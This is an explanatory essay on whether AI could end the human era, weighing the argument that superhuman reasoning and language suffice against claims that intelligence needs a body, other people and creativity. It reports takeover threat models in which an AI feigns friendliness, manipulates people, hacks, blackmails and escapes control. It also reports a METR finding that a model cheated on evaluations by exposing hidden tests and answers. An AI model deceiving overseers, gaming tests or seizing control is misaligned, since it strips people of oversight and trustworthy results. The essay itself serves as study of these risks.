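# Could AI End the Human Era If Intelligence Is More Than the Brain?

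## What it would mean for the human era to end

The human era is the period in which humans decide the course of events on Earth. Writers have argued since the 1960s about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could end that period, and they disagree partly about what intelligence is. Some hold that a machine better than people only at reasoning and language could displace humanity, meaning that humans would lose their deciding role whether or not they survived. Others reply that intelligence also involves a body, other people and creativity, and that machines may lack these. The phrase "the end of the human era" predates the present dispute and covers several very different events.

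### Where the phrase comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) made the argument that most later versions rest on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

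Good's definition requires superiority at everything a mind does, but his inference uses only the ability to design machines. A machine that excelled at this but was mediocre at poetry or diplomacy would start the same chain of improvements. It is less clear whether the chain would continue, since one improvement does not guarantee more and each step may be harder than the last. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that proposes and tests changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. The paper cautions that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

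Good opened his paper by claiming that the survival of man depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but he did not predict that it would end the human era.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, reached a darker conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that people would be able to build a superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Soon after that, he predicted, "the human era will be ended". He named several routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. On any of them, he reasoned, greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress and create still more intelligent minds at a still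 faster pace. He compared this to the rise of humankind. Natural selection tests its solutions in the world, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those experiments much faster still, he argued, would differ from people roughly as much as people differ from other animals. Vinge rejected the idea that Good's machine would remain a tool, since humans are not the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

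Vinge thought the human era could end in several ways, all of which would leave ordinary human beings no longer deciding what happens. One was physical extinction, which he said might not be the scariest possibility, given the ways people treat animals. In the more hopeful futures, humans would become "their own successors" by enlarging their minds, while those who stayed as they were could expect to be treated kindly and perhaps to seem in charge. He also allowed that none of this might happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds are sound, machines would become very powerful without the runaway growth in intelligence he described.

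Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023. At that date, no machine surpassed people in all areas, and people still ran the world's affairs. But he also wrote in the essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his outer limit has not passed, though Good's has. The missed dates count against the method of forecasting, which in Vinge's case relied heavily on the growth of computer hardware. They do not test the claim that superhuman intelligence would end the human era if it came, because it has not come.

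James Barrat, an American author and documentary filmmaker, brought the phrase to general readers with *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013), a title that combines Good's last invention with Vinge's human era. Barrat first describes how a machine of roughly human ability could improve itself until it far exceeded its makers. Drawing on interviews with AI researchers, he then stresses how hard it would be to control such a machine, or even to predict what it would do. He emphasizes threats to human existence, whereas Vinge emphasized a transformation that people might or might not survive. A second edition appeared in 2023, the year Vinge's thirty years expired. In the new preface, Barrat welcomes the many researchers who had by then joined the warning, but writes that he is frightened by the way companies had released systems built on large language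 models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce language.

### Human-level and superhuman

Human-level AI can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person. Superhuman AI far exceeds the best people at particular abilities, so the term is vague unless those abilities are specified. Vinge wrote in 1993 that chess programs already played better than almost all humans, and they have since overtaken the world champions. A chess program is superhuman at choosing moves, but it cannot hold a conversation or plan a holiday, and nobody fears that it will displace humanity. Good had all intellectual activities in mind, while the dispute about reasoning and language concerns only those two abilities.

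Vinge also distinguished between speed and quality. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He thought even this would be hard to confine, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has, in effect, years to devise advice that would also set the prisoner free. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

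Reaching human-level intelligence and going far past it are also separate events, possibly with a long interval between them. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts about the two events separately (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The experts expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence in less than thirty years. An intelligence explosion of the kind Vinge imagined would take far less time.

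### Four outcomes under one phrase

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate. Extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization, even one unlike today's. Permanent disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the future, with no realistic way to regain it.

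Human extinction would end the human era on any reading, and so would permanent disempowerment. The collapse of industrial civilization would not necessarily end it. Survivors would have lost most of their powers, but if no machine had taken over, they would still be the only ones making decisions, and the era would still be human, though much poorer. Showing that AI could wreck civilization is therefore not enough to show that it could displace humanity.

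The fourth outcome is a willing handover. People might let machines take the deciding role because the machines do the work better, or because they regard the machines as heirs. Vinge's humans who become their own successors are a similar case. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that successors complicate the classification, because anyone who thinks humanity's prospects could survive in its descendants or other heirs would have to revise the rule that extinction always destroys those prospects.

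People who hand power to AI are only delegating if they can take it back; otherwise they are permanently disempowered, though by consent. That consent may be weak, because power can be transferred without anyone voting for it. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks, told the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy and of society "we are handing over more and more power to it". A hospital hands over one decision and an army another, each for a sensible reason, and together these choices may lead to an outcome that nobody involved would have chosen.

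Suppose that people in some future are healthy, numerous and rich, but machines make every important decision. Whether the human era has ended depends on whether these people could change the arrangement if they wanted to. If they could replace or overrule the machines, they have delegated a great deal but still hold the deciding role. If any attempt would fail, they are permanently disempowered, however pleasant their lives. The difference may be hard for people living in that future to see, because formal authority can outlast real influence. Parliaments might go on meeting and passing laws that change nothing. Awkwardly, this definition also implies that the human era would continue if a handful of people used AI to rule everyone else. That would be a different kind of catastrophe, because nearly all of humanity would be powerless even though human beings would still be deciding the course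 of events.

A disaster does not end the human era if people can recover from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% under business as usual. Catastrophic meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Events on that scale would be terrible, but the world has lived through worse. Even a collapse that lasted for centuries would not end the human era if rebuilding remained possible, and failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

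Sienicki and Sienicki put the two cases into one formula. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, let E be the arrival of any of their three permanent outcomes, and let Q be the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe were 20% and the chance of coming through it were 95%, catastrophe would add only one percentage point to the total. The comfortable population belongs to the last term because it reaches a permanent outcome without a catastrophe. Someone who thinks only about disasters will leave that term out, but nothing in the formula implies that it is small.

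### What AI researchers expect

The latest large survey of AI researchers on these outcomes comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has run these surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake.

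The main question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces from the 2023 round. The median answer in December 2024 was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% among 1,321 researchers a year earlier. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. This may be why the median doubled while the mean rose much less.

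The researchers' answers varied widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the same survey answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that this share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the version.

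The question covers both extinction and disempowerment and sets no date. A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone and one who expects people to live comfortably under its rule could both answer 10%. The question also doesn't distinguish willing from unwilling disempowerment. Individual forecasts that sound similar often concern something else. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance above 10%, but the L.A. Times reported that he meant extinction alone, within a decade. That is a far stronger claim than the survey median. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the risk of extinction at about 50%, though his statement as cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* has no time limit.

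According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that it also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The results depend heavily on wording, too. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the even-odds date for automating every occupation at 2098. The organisers cannot fully explain the gap. Experts in building AI may also not be experts on its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The survey is good evidence that a large share of publishing researchers take the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

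### The two arguments

A probability estimate does not include the reasons behind it. Those reasons fall into two rival arguments about what a machine would need to displace people.

The sufficiency argument holds that reasoning and language let humans out-think other animals and so come to run the planet. A machine that far exceeded the best people at both could therefore take control from humans, whatever else it lacked.

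In the missing-capacity argument, intelligence depends on more than the brain: it also requires having a body, living among other people and being able to create. On this view, machines could not displace humanity, however well they reasoned and talked, because they lack these capacities.

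## The argument that reasoning and language would be enough

Several writers have defended the sufficiency argument, each in a somewhat different form. What they share comes to five premises:

1. Humans came to dominate the Earth through shared reasoning and language, not through strength.
2. Law, finance, software, science and government run largely on words, numbers and code.
3. Machines can surpass people at handling words, numbers and code.
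4. Whatever else a machine needs, it can get from people or from other machines.
5. A machine in that position would push people aside, or people would hand it control.

If all five hold, the human era could end even though the machine had only part of human intelligence.

Premises 2 and 3 alone would not give this result. They imply that machines could do most of a society's paperwork, but an accountant can do all of a firm's paperwork without owning the firm. Premise 4 directly answers the missing-capacity argument, since a machine with no hands might hire people who have them. Premise 5 connects ability to control. A machine could take the deciding role or people could give it away, and either would be enough.

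Doubts about individual premises add up. If, for example, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The probability of displacement could be higher, because AI might displace humanity by a route the argument leaves out.

How institutions work bears on premise 2, and test results bear on premise 3. Premises 1, 4 and 5 are still to be tested. They concern why humans came to dominate, what software can do in the physical world, and what machines would try to do or people would let them do.

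### Three versions

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the version of the argument that relies most on language. In the transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (World Economic Forum, 2026), he argues that people took over the world because words let them get thousands, and later millions, of strangers to cooperate. Engineers make weapons and soldiers use them, but somebody first has to persuade the soldiers to form an army. Harari called this ability humanity's "superpower" and said machines were about to take it away.

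He concluded that AI will take over anything "made of words", including law, books and religion. His most developed example was Judaism, in which, he said, words in books have final authority and people gain authority by learning them. No person can remember every Jewish text, but a machine easily can, so he asked what happens to such a religion when its greatest expert is an AI.

Harari himself limited this argument. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, machines already do it better than many people. But people who watch their own thoughts also find feelings that have no words, such as pain, fear and love, and he saw "zero evidence" that AIs feel anything. A machine might describe love better than any poet without feeling it. He said that whether humans still have a place depends on the place they give to feelings and to wisdom that words cannot express, but he did not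 claim that feelings would keep people in charge. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, suggested that people might go on preferring human authors, just as they still watch human sprinters. Harari responded by asking whether people would follow a financial adviser with a life story or an AI that has no story but gives better advice. He also conceded that, for the moment, people "still think better", so his claim that AI will take over words is a forecast.

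The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a broader case in *Superintelligence*. The book's description in the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) starts from premise 1, that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on a machine with greater general intelligence.

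Bostrom then asked which abilities a machine would need to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists six and the use of each:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control;
- hacking, to steal computers, money and infrastructure;
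- technology research, to create weapons and surveillance;
- economic productivity, to pay for everything else.

A machine could exercise most of these through a screen, though technology research would eventually need a laboratory. It would not have to start with all six, because a machine that was very good at AI research might use that skill to build the social skills it lacked. This is a serious difficulty for the missing-capacity argument, because anyone making it has to show that machines could not acquire a capacity, not only that today's machines lack it.

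Bostrom's scenario begins with an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. The AI then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and later acts openly. Bostrom counts a machine as having one of the six "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilization.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) calls Bostrom's definition of superintelligence fuzzy because it covers performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The paper also notes that the six abilities he lists closely match his instrumental goals, which are things a machine would pursue because they help it achieve other goals. For example, the abilities include intelligence amplification, and the goals include cognitive enhancement. The match suggests that Bostrom arrived at the abilities by asking what a takeover would require. They may well be the right abilities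 for a takeover, but the list gives no reason to expect that a machine that reasons well will have them.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputed the step from intelligence to power. He pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size preceded humanity's enormous gain in power, while the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such gain. Bostrom compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice, but that doesn't give them control over how mice live.

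*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a later list that stays closer to the systems companies now build: deception, persuasion, programming, cybersecurity, AI research and long-term planning. It describes a machine that plans and gathers resources, gains influence through propaganda, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. The paper also says that trying to anticipate how a superintelligence might escape control is futile, so this sequence is best read as an example.

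Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most drastic version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They define intelligence by the work it does. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's companion website, divides that work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another). The stock market predicts share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers a chess game, though neither works like a brain. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to imagine "artificial book smarts", so their argument does not depend on language as such.

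They separate the two kinds of work because only prediction has an objective score. Suppose that the sky is blue on 80% of days and that developers reward an AI according to the probability it gave to what actually happened. Always answering "100% blue" would earn 0.8 on average, whereas the honest answer of 80% would earn only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The AI would learn to exaggerate. If developers instead reward the logarithm of that probability, an AI that answers "blue" with probability *p* can expect

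0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is exactly 0.8. Honesty then pays best, and more data and computing power tend to make predictions more accurate. Steering has no such score, because skilled systems can steer towards quite different destinations.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the book's argument for how this leads to extinction. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers and do not understand what results. Training shapes behaviour only indirectly, so the system ends up with goals that nobody chose. It pursues them persistently and takes the resources it needs, much as people clear the forests where orangutans live without wishing them any harm. People lose if they resist, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a machine only as capable as a moderately gifted human genius could win, because it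 could copy itself immediately, think faster and never rest. For physical work it could pay people, blackmail them, or take over infrastructure and robots.

The book compares this contest to a game against Stockfish, in which anyone can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. Chess suits the argument unusually well, however, because both players see the whole board, neither can change the rules, and the pieces go where the players put them. In a struggle for control of the world, much is hidden, and each side must often rely on people who may refuse to cooperate. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, criticizes the book for offering a chain of thought experiments and "unexamined premises" instead of the extraordinary evidence such a claim needs.

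The versions of the argument differ in what would refute them. Proof that machines feel nothing would matter to Harari, because feelings may be what secures humans a place in his future, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares. Their *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* (If Anyone Builds It) answers that such a special quality is unlikely and "not especially relevant", since the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) makes the same point in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* with submarines, which move faster than fish although they have no fins to paddle.

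The three versions also end differently. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction. In Bostrom's version, a machine takes control and perhaps kills people at the outset to remove opposition. Harari imagines people surviving among institutions they no longer understand, which would be closer to permanent disempowerment.

### What runs on words

Premise 2 is easiest to judge by following one decision from start to finish. Suppose a baker borrows money for a new oven and later fails to repay it.

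| Step | The symbolic part | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Forms, accounts, proof of identity | A baker who wants the loan |
| Credit decision | An estimate of the chance of repayment | Authority to lend the bank's money |
| Contract | The text of the agreement | Consent from both sides |
| Payment | New figures in two accounts | Working computers, and people who accept the money |
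| Use of the loan | Orders and invoices | Someone to build the oven, install it and bake |
| Lawsuit | Claims, evidence, a written judgment | A judge with the authority to decide |
| Enforcement | A court order | Officers who remove the oven, by force if necessary |

Every step involves words or numbers, but none can be completed with them alone. The premise still holds, because it is only that such institutions run *largely* on symbols, and the choices in this story fall in the symbolic column. The officers who come for the oven go to the address on the order without recalculating the debt. Whoever controls the credit estimate and the text of the judgment therefore controls where force is used, as long as everyone later in the process follows the documents.

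People can interrupt that sequence. A bank manager can overrule the estimate, a judge can reject the claim, and an officer can refuse to go. But they are an effective check only if they examine the case before them, so a judge who signs a stack of default judgments without reading them is a weak check.

The other fields in premise 2 depend on symbols to different degrees. Software comes closest to running on symbols alone, since an installed program needs no further consent as long as the power stays on. Science depends on them less, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note, predicting the physical world often means building apparatus, and perhaps discovering halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. Government writes laws and keeps records, but it also employs police and soldiers.

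Harari would reply that soldiers obey because somebody has persuaded them. This is a good reply, but it also helps his opponents, because force that depends on persuasion depends on the continuing consent of the people who use it. They can withdraw that consent from a machine, as they can from a human ruler.

### Writing law and making law

Writing excellent legal text does not give a machine the power to make law. Even if it drafted a tax bill better than any government lawyer could, the bill would bind nobody until a legislature adopted it by the proper procedure and courts and officials treated it as binding. Human lawyers do not gain the power to make law by drafting well either.

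Harari's prediction about law involves both reasoning and language. If laws consist of words, a machine that is better with words can take over legal research, drafting and argument, but it can take over legal authority only if people grant it. Harari seems to recognize this, because he ended the speech by asking leaders whether they would accept AIs as legal persons. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a summary of the session, lists holding property, filing lawsuits and operating businesses among the rights at stake. These rights fall well short of the power to make law, since companies are already legal persons that own property and go to court but cannot pass statutes.

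Companies influence statutes, and an AI could do the same on a larger scale. Legislators who vote for drafts they can't understand would have formal authority without real influence. Harari described a financial system, designed by AIs, that no human understands. A regulator would still have full legal power over that system but wouldn't know how to use it. Both cases belong to the second branch of premise 5.

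### How far machines have surpassed people

There is a general reason to think premise 3 is true. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that the human brain has tight limits on cell count, energy, memory and signal speed, and that artificial systems need not share them. How far machines already surpass people depends on the kind of task.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of research-level mathematics problems. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 97.6% on it. Someone other than the model chose each problem, and a computer can check the answers, so the test doesn't measure the ability to decide which questions deserve an answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also claims a success outside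 such tests. It credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks.

In 2024, leading models outscored human specialists on the hardest subset of GPQA, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question lists four possible answers, one of them correct. Working scientists rarely have that help, and the test involves no experiments.

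Unfamiliar puzzles were supposed to be harder, because a model cannot prepare for them by reading. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports both scores and adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

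OpenAI had shown in July how much the harness can matter. On one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's own harness, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress older material. This makes it hard to compare models fairly, but it does little to weaken premise 3, because a machine that displaced people could use supporting software too. The games' content is a more important limit. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's own caution that closed puzzles, in which the same move always has the same effect, do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

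Longer tasks are closer to ordinary work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that the best models now finish tasks of about one working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks in a year. Faisal adds that the same models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. The title of the underlying update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

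Cheating is one cause of that difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would later face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post.) Cheating makes the score a poorer measure of reasoning, but it also gives the sufficiency argument a different kind of evidence, because finding a way around the rules of a computer system is close to what Bostrom meant by hacking.

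Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest objection to these measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, where the tasks that models manage are far shorter. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. The internal data are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give the models. But Naam's point fits the scoring rule that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Developers can most easily train a system on tasks they can score, and evaluators can most easily test it on the same tasks, so high scores are poor evidence of how well it does work that nobody knows how to score.

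This gap is widest in law and finance, two of the five fields in premise 2. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish press report, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. Every model scored zero in law, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, where systems had to find the information they needed among thousands of files. SemiAnalysis blames safety filters for some of the low totals, but the filters intervened in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so they don't explain the zeros in law. The tasks came from 14 companies that sell training data to AI developers and may benefit from problems that current models fail. The 12% score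 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks a human professional would finish in eight hours.

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, two weeks later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, though this is only OpenAI's claim. The test does measure reliability, because a submission with an invented citation scores zero. But Astra's pass rate could still be low, even if it is more than double Fable's.

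Premise 3 is therefore well supported for problems with checkable answers but unproven for long professional work, including much of the work that premise 2 relies on. The premise claims only that machines *can* surpass people, and the trend gives reason to doubt that the gap will last. Versions of the argument differ in how much superiority they require. These tests compare machines with individual people or small groups, while Bostrom's superpowers would have to exceed the combined abilities of everyone else on Earth, who can use AI too. Yudkowsky and Soares require much less of any single machine because they expect a great many copies of it to work together.

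## What "intelligence is more than the brain" means, and what it would have to prove

High scores on tests of reasoning and language would matter less if intelligence consisted largely of something else. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think it does, and critics of the sufficiency argument have adopted the idea that intelligence is more than the brain. The phrase covers several claims, most of which began as attempts to explain how people think, so using any of them to forecast what machines will do takes further argument.

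### Bodies, tools, groups and separate abilities

The claims about bodies, tools and groups oppose a standard picture of thinking as computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* describes a process in which the senses turn light or sound into symbols, and the brain transforms the symbols by rules to produce a sentence, a memory or a perception. All of this happens in the nervous system. *4E Cognition* (Newen and Gallagher, 2026) divides the opposing view into four theses: that cognition is embodied, embedded, enacted and extended.

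Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world, not on the brain alone. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed a radical version, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a bacterium. Processes that span the bacterium and its surroundings create and maintain it, and in the same way, processes that span brain, body and world produce thinking. On this view, mental processes are an enriched form of ordinary biological ones, with no sharp line between them. If this is right, a computer may lack the biological processes from which thought develops. But staying alive is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving some problems, such as arithmetic, which a pocket calculator can do and a bacterium can't.

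Perception offers a more modest case. Someone who walks towards a square sees its edges shift differently from a diamond's, so movement helps reveal the shape and the brain has less to work out. But a camera on a trolley would receive the same shifting pattern, so a machine could get this benefit too.

Other philosophers argue that thinking can include things outside the body. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the mind takes about a second, compared with about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape would fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process everyone would call thinking if it happened in the head is still thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

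Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears the same news, remembers the address and walks there too. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. One objection is that Otto could lose the notebook. They reply that brains also fail, for instance in sleep or drunkenness, and that the notebook only has to be reliably available when he needs it.

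This view gives little reason to think that machines can't rival humans. If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, a database or robot arm that a machine can always use could be part of the machine's mind. A critic who accepts the view therefore can't determine what a machine lacks by inspecting only its program. The view also makes humans and machines harder to separate, because an AI assistant that Otto consulted as constantly as his notebook might be part of Otto.

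Thinking can also be spread over a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from Edwin Hutchins, in which navigating a large Navy ship takes more mental work than any one person can do, so the crew divides it among specialists. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), Joseph Henrich makes a similar claim about whole cultures. He argues that people copy one another so faithfully that knowledge builds up over generations, and that this "collective brain" is the real unit of human intelligence. On that view, a machine should be compared with a civilization rather than with one human brain. But machines could also join these groups. Some of the ship's navigators could be machines, and language models already learn from much of what earlier generations wrote.

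The psychologist Howard Gardner claimed that there are seven kinds of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists them: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and interpersonal (understanding others). By Gardner's count, a machine could far exceed everyone at reasoning and language and still lack the other five.

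The usual objection is that people who score well on reasoning tests also tend to score well on tests of language, spatial problems and other tasks. If the seven were entirely separate, a person's score on one would barely predict their scores on the others. Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it, so that someone can have a high *g* and also an unusually good musical sense. These correlations hold among people but do not automatically carry over to machines, and chess programs do not fit them at all.

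In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and no scientific measure ranks squirrels, dolphins and parrots on a single scale. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but because every design involves trade-offs, "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this with physical work. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class beat people at speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do.

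The comparison weakens his case if the question is whether AI could displace people. Different machines took over most heavy work without any one of them having to do all of it. Several AI systems could divide up the work of running a society in the same way.

### Mitchell's case against the brain alone

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell turned the research on embodiment into a criticism of her own field. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes four fallacies that make forecasts about AI overconfident, and one of them is that intelligence is all in the brain. (The others are that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, that tasks people find easy are easy for machines, and that a program or test named after a human ability really involves that ability.)

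She finds the fallacy early in the history of AI. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Researchers later turned from symbols to neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain, but they still treated the body as irrelevant. Some tried to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. One philosopher thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software. Mitchell points out that this assumes no body is needed.

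Against this, she cites evidence that the brain structures that control thinking are richly linked to those that control the senses and movement. Everyday language is further evidence, because people describe abstract things through physical metaphors, such as calling an election a race. She adds that emotions, and even the "irrational" biases of social life, may be part of what makes intelligence possible. To her, human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system, and it is "not at all clear" that its attributes can be separated.

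The evidence supports that careful conclusion. In the only general intelligence anyone has studied, reasoning didn't develop by itself, so engineers who try to build it alone have some reason to expect trouble. But the evidence comes from human brains and languages, so it can't show that a different design must fail. Experiments on grounding, the connection of words and concepts to perception and action, test part of this question more directly.

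Critics reply that Mitchell's notion of embodiment is too loose to exclude machines. She quotes the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, who holds that embodied knowledge draws on several senses and that thoughts are inseparable from perception, action and emotion. Models that learn from pictures and text already combine several kinds of input. Programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated game perceive and act, though only inside the game. Emotion is the remaining requirement, but even if the body is crucial to human emotions, it does not follow that all emotions need a body.

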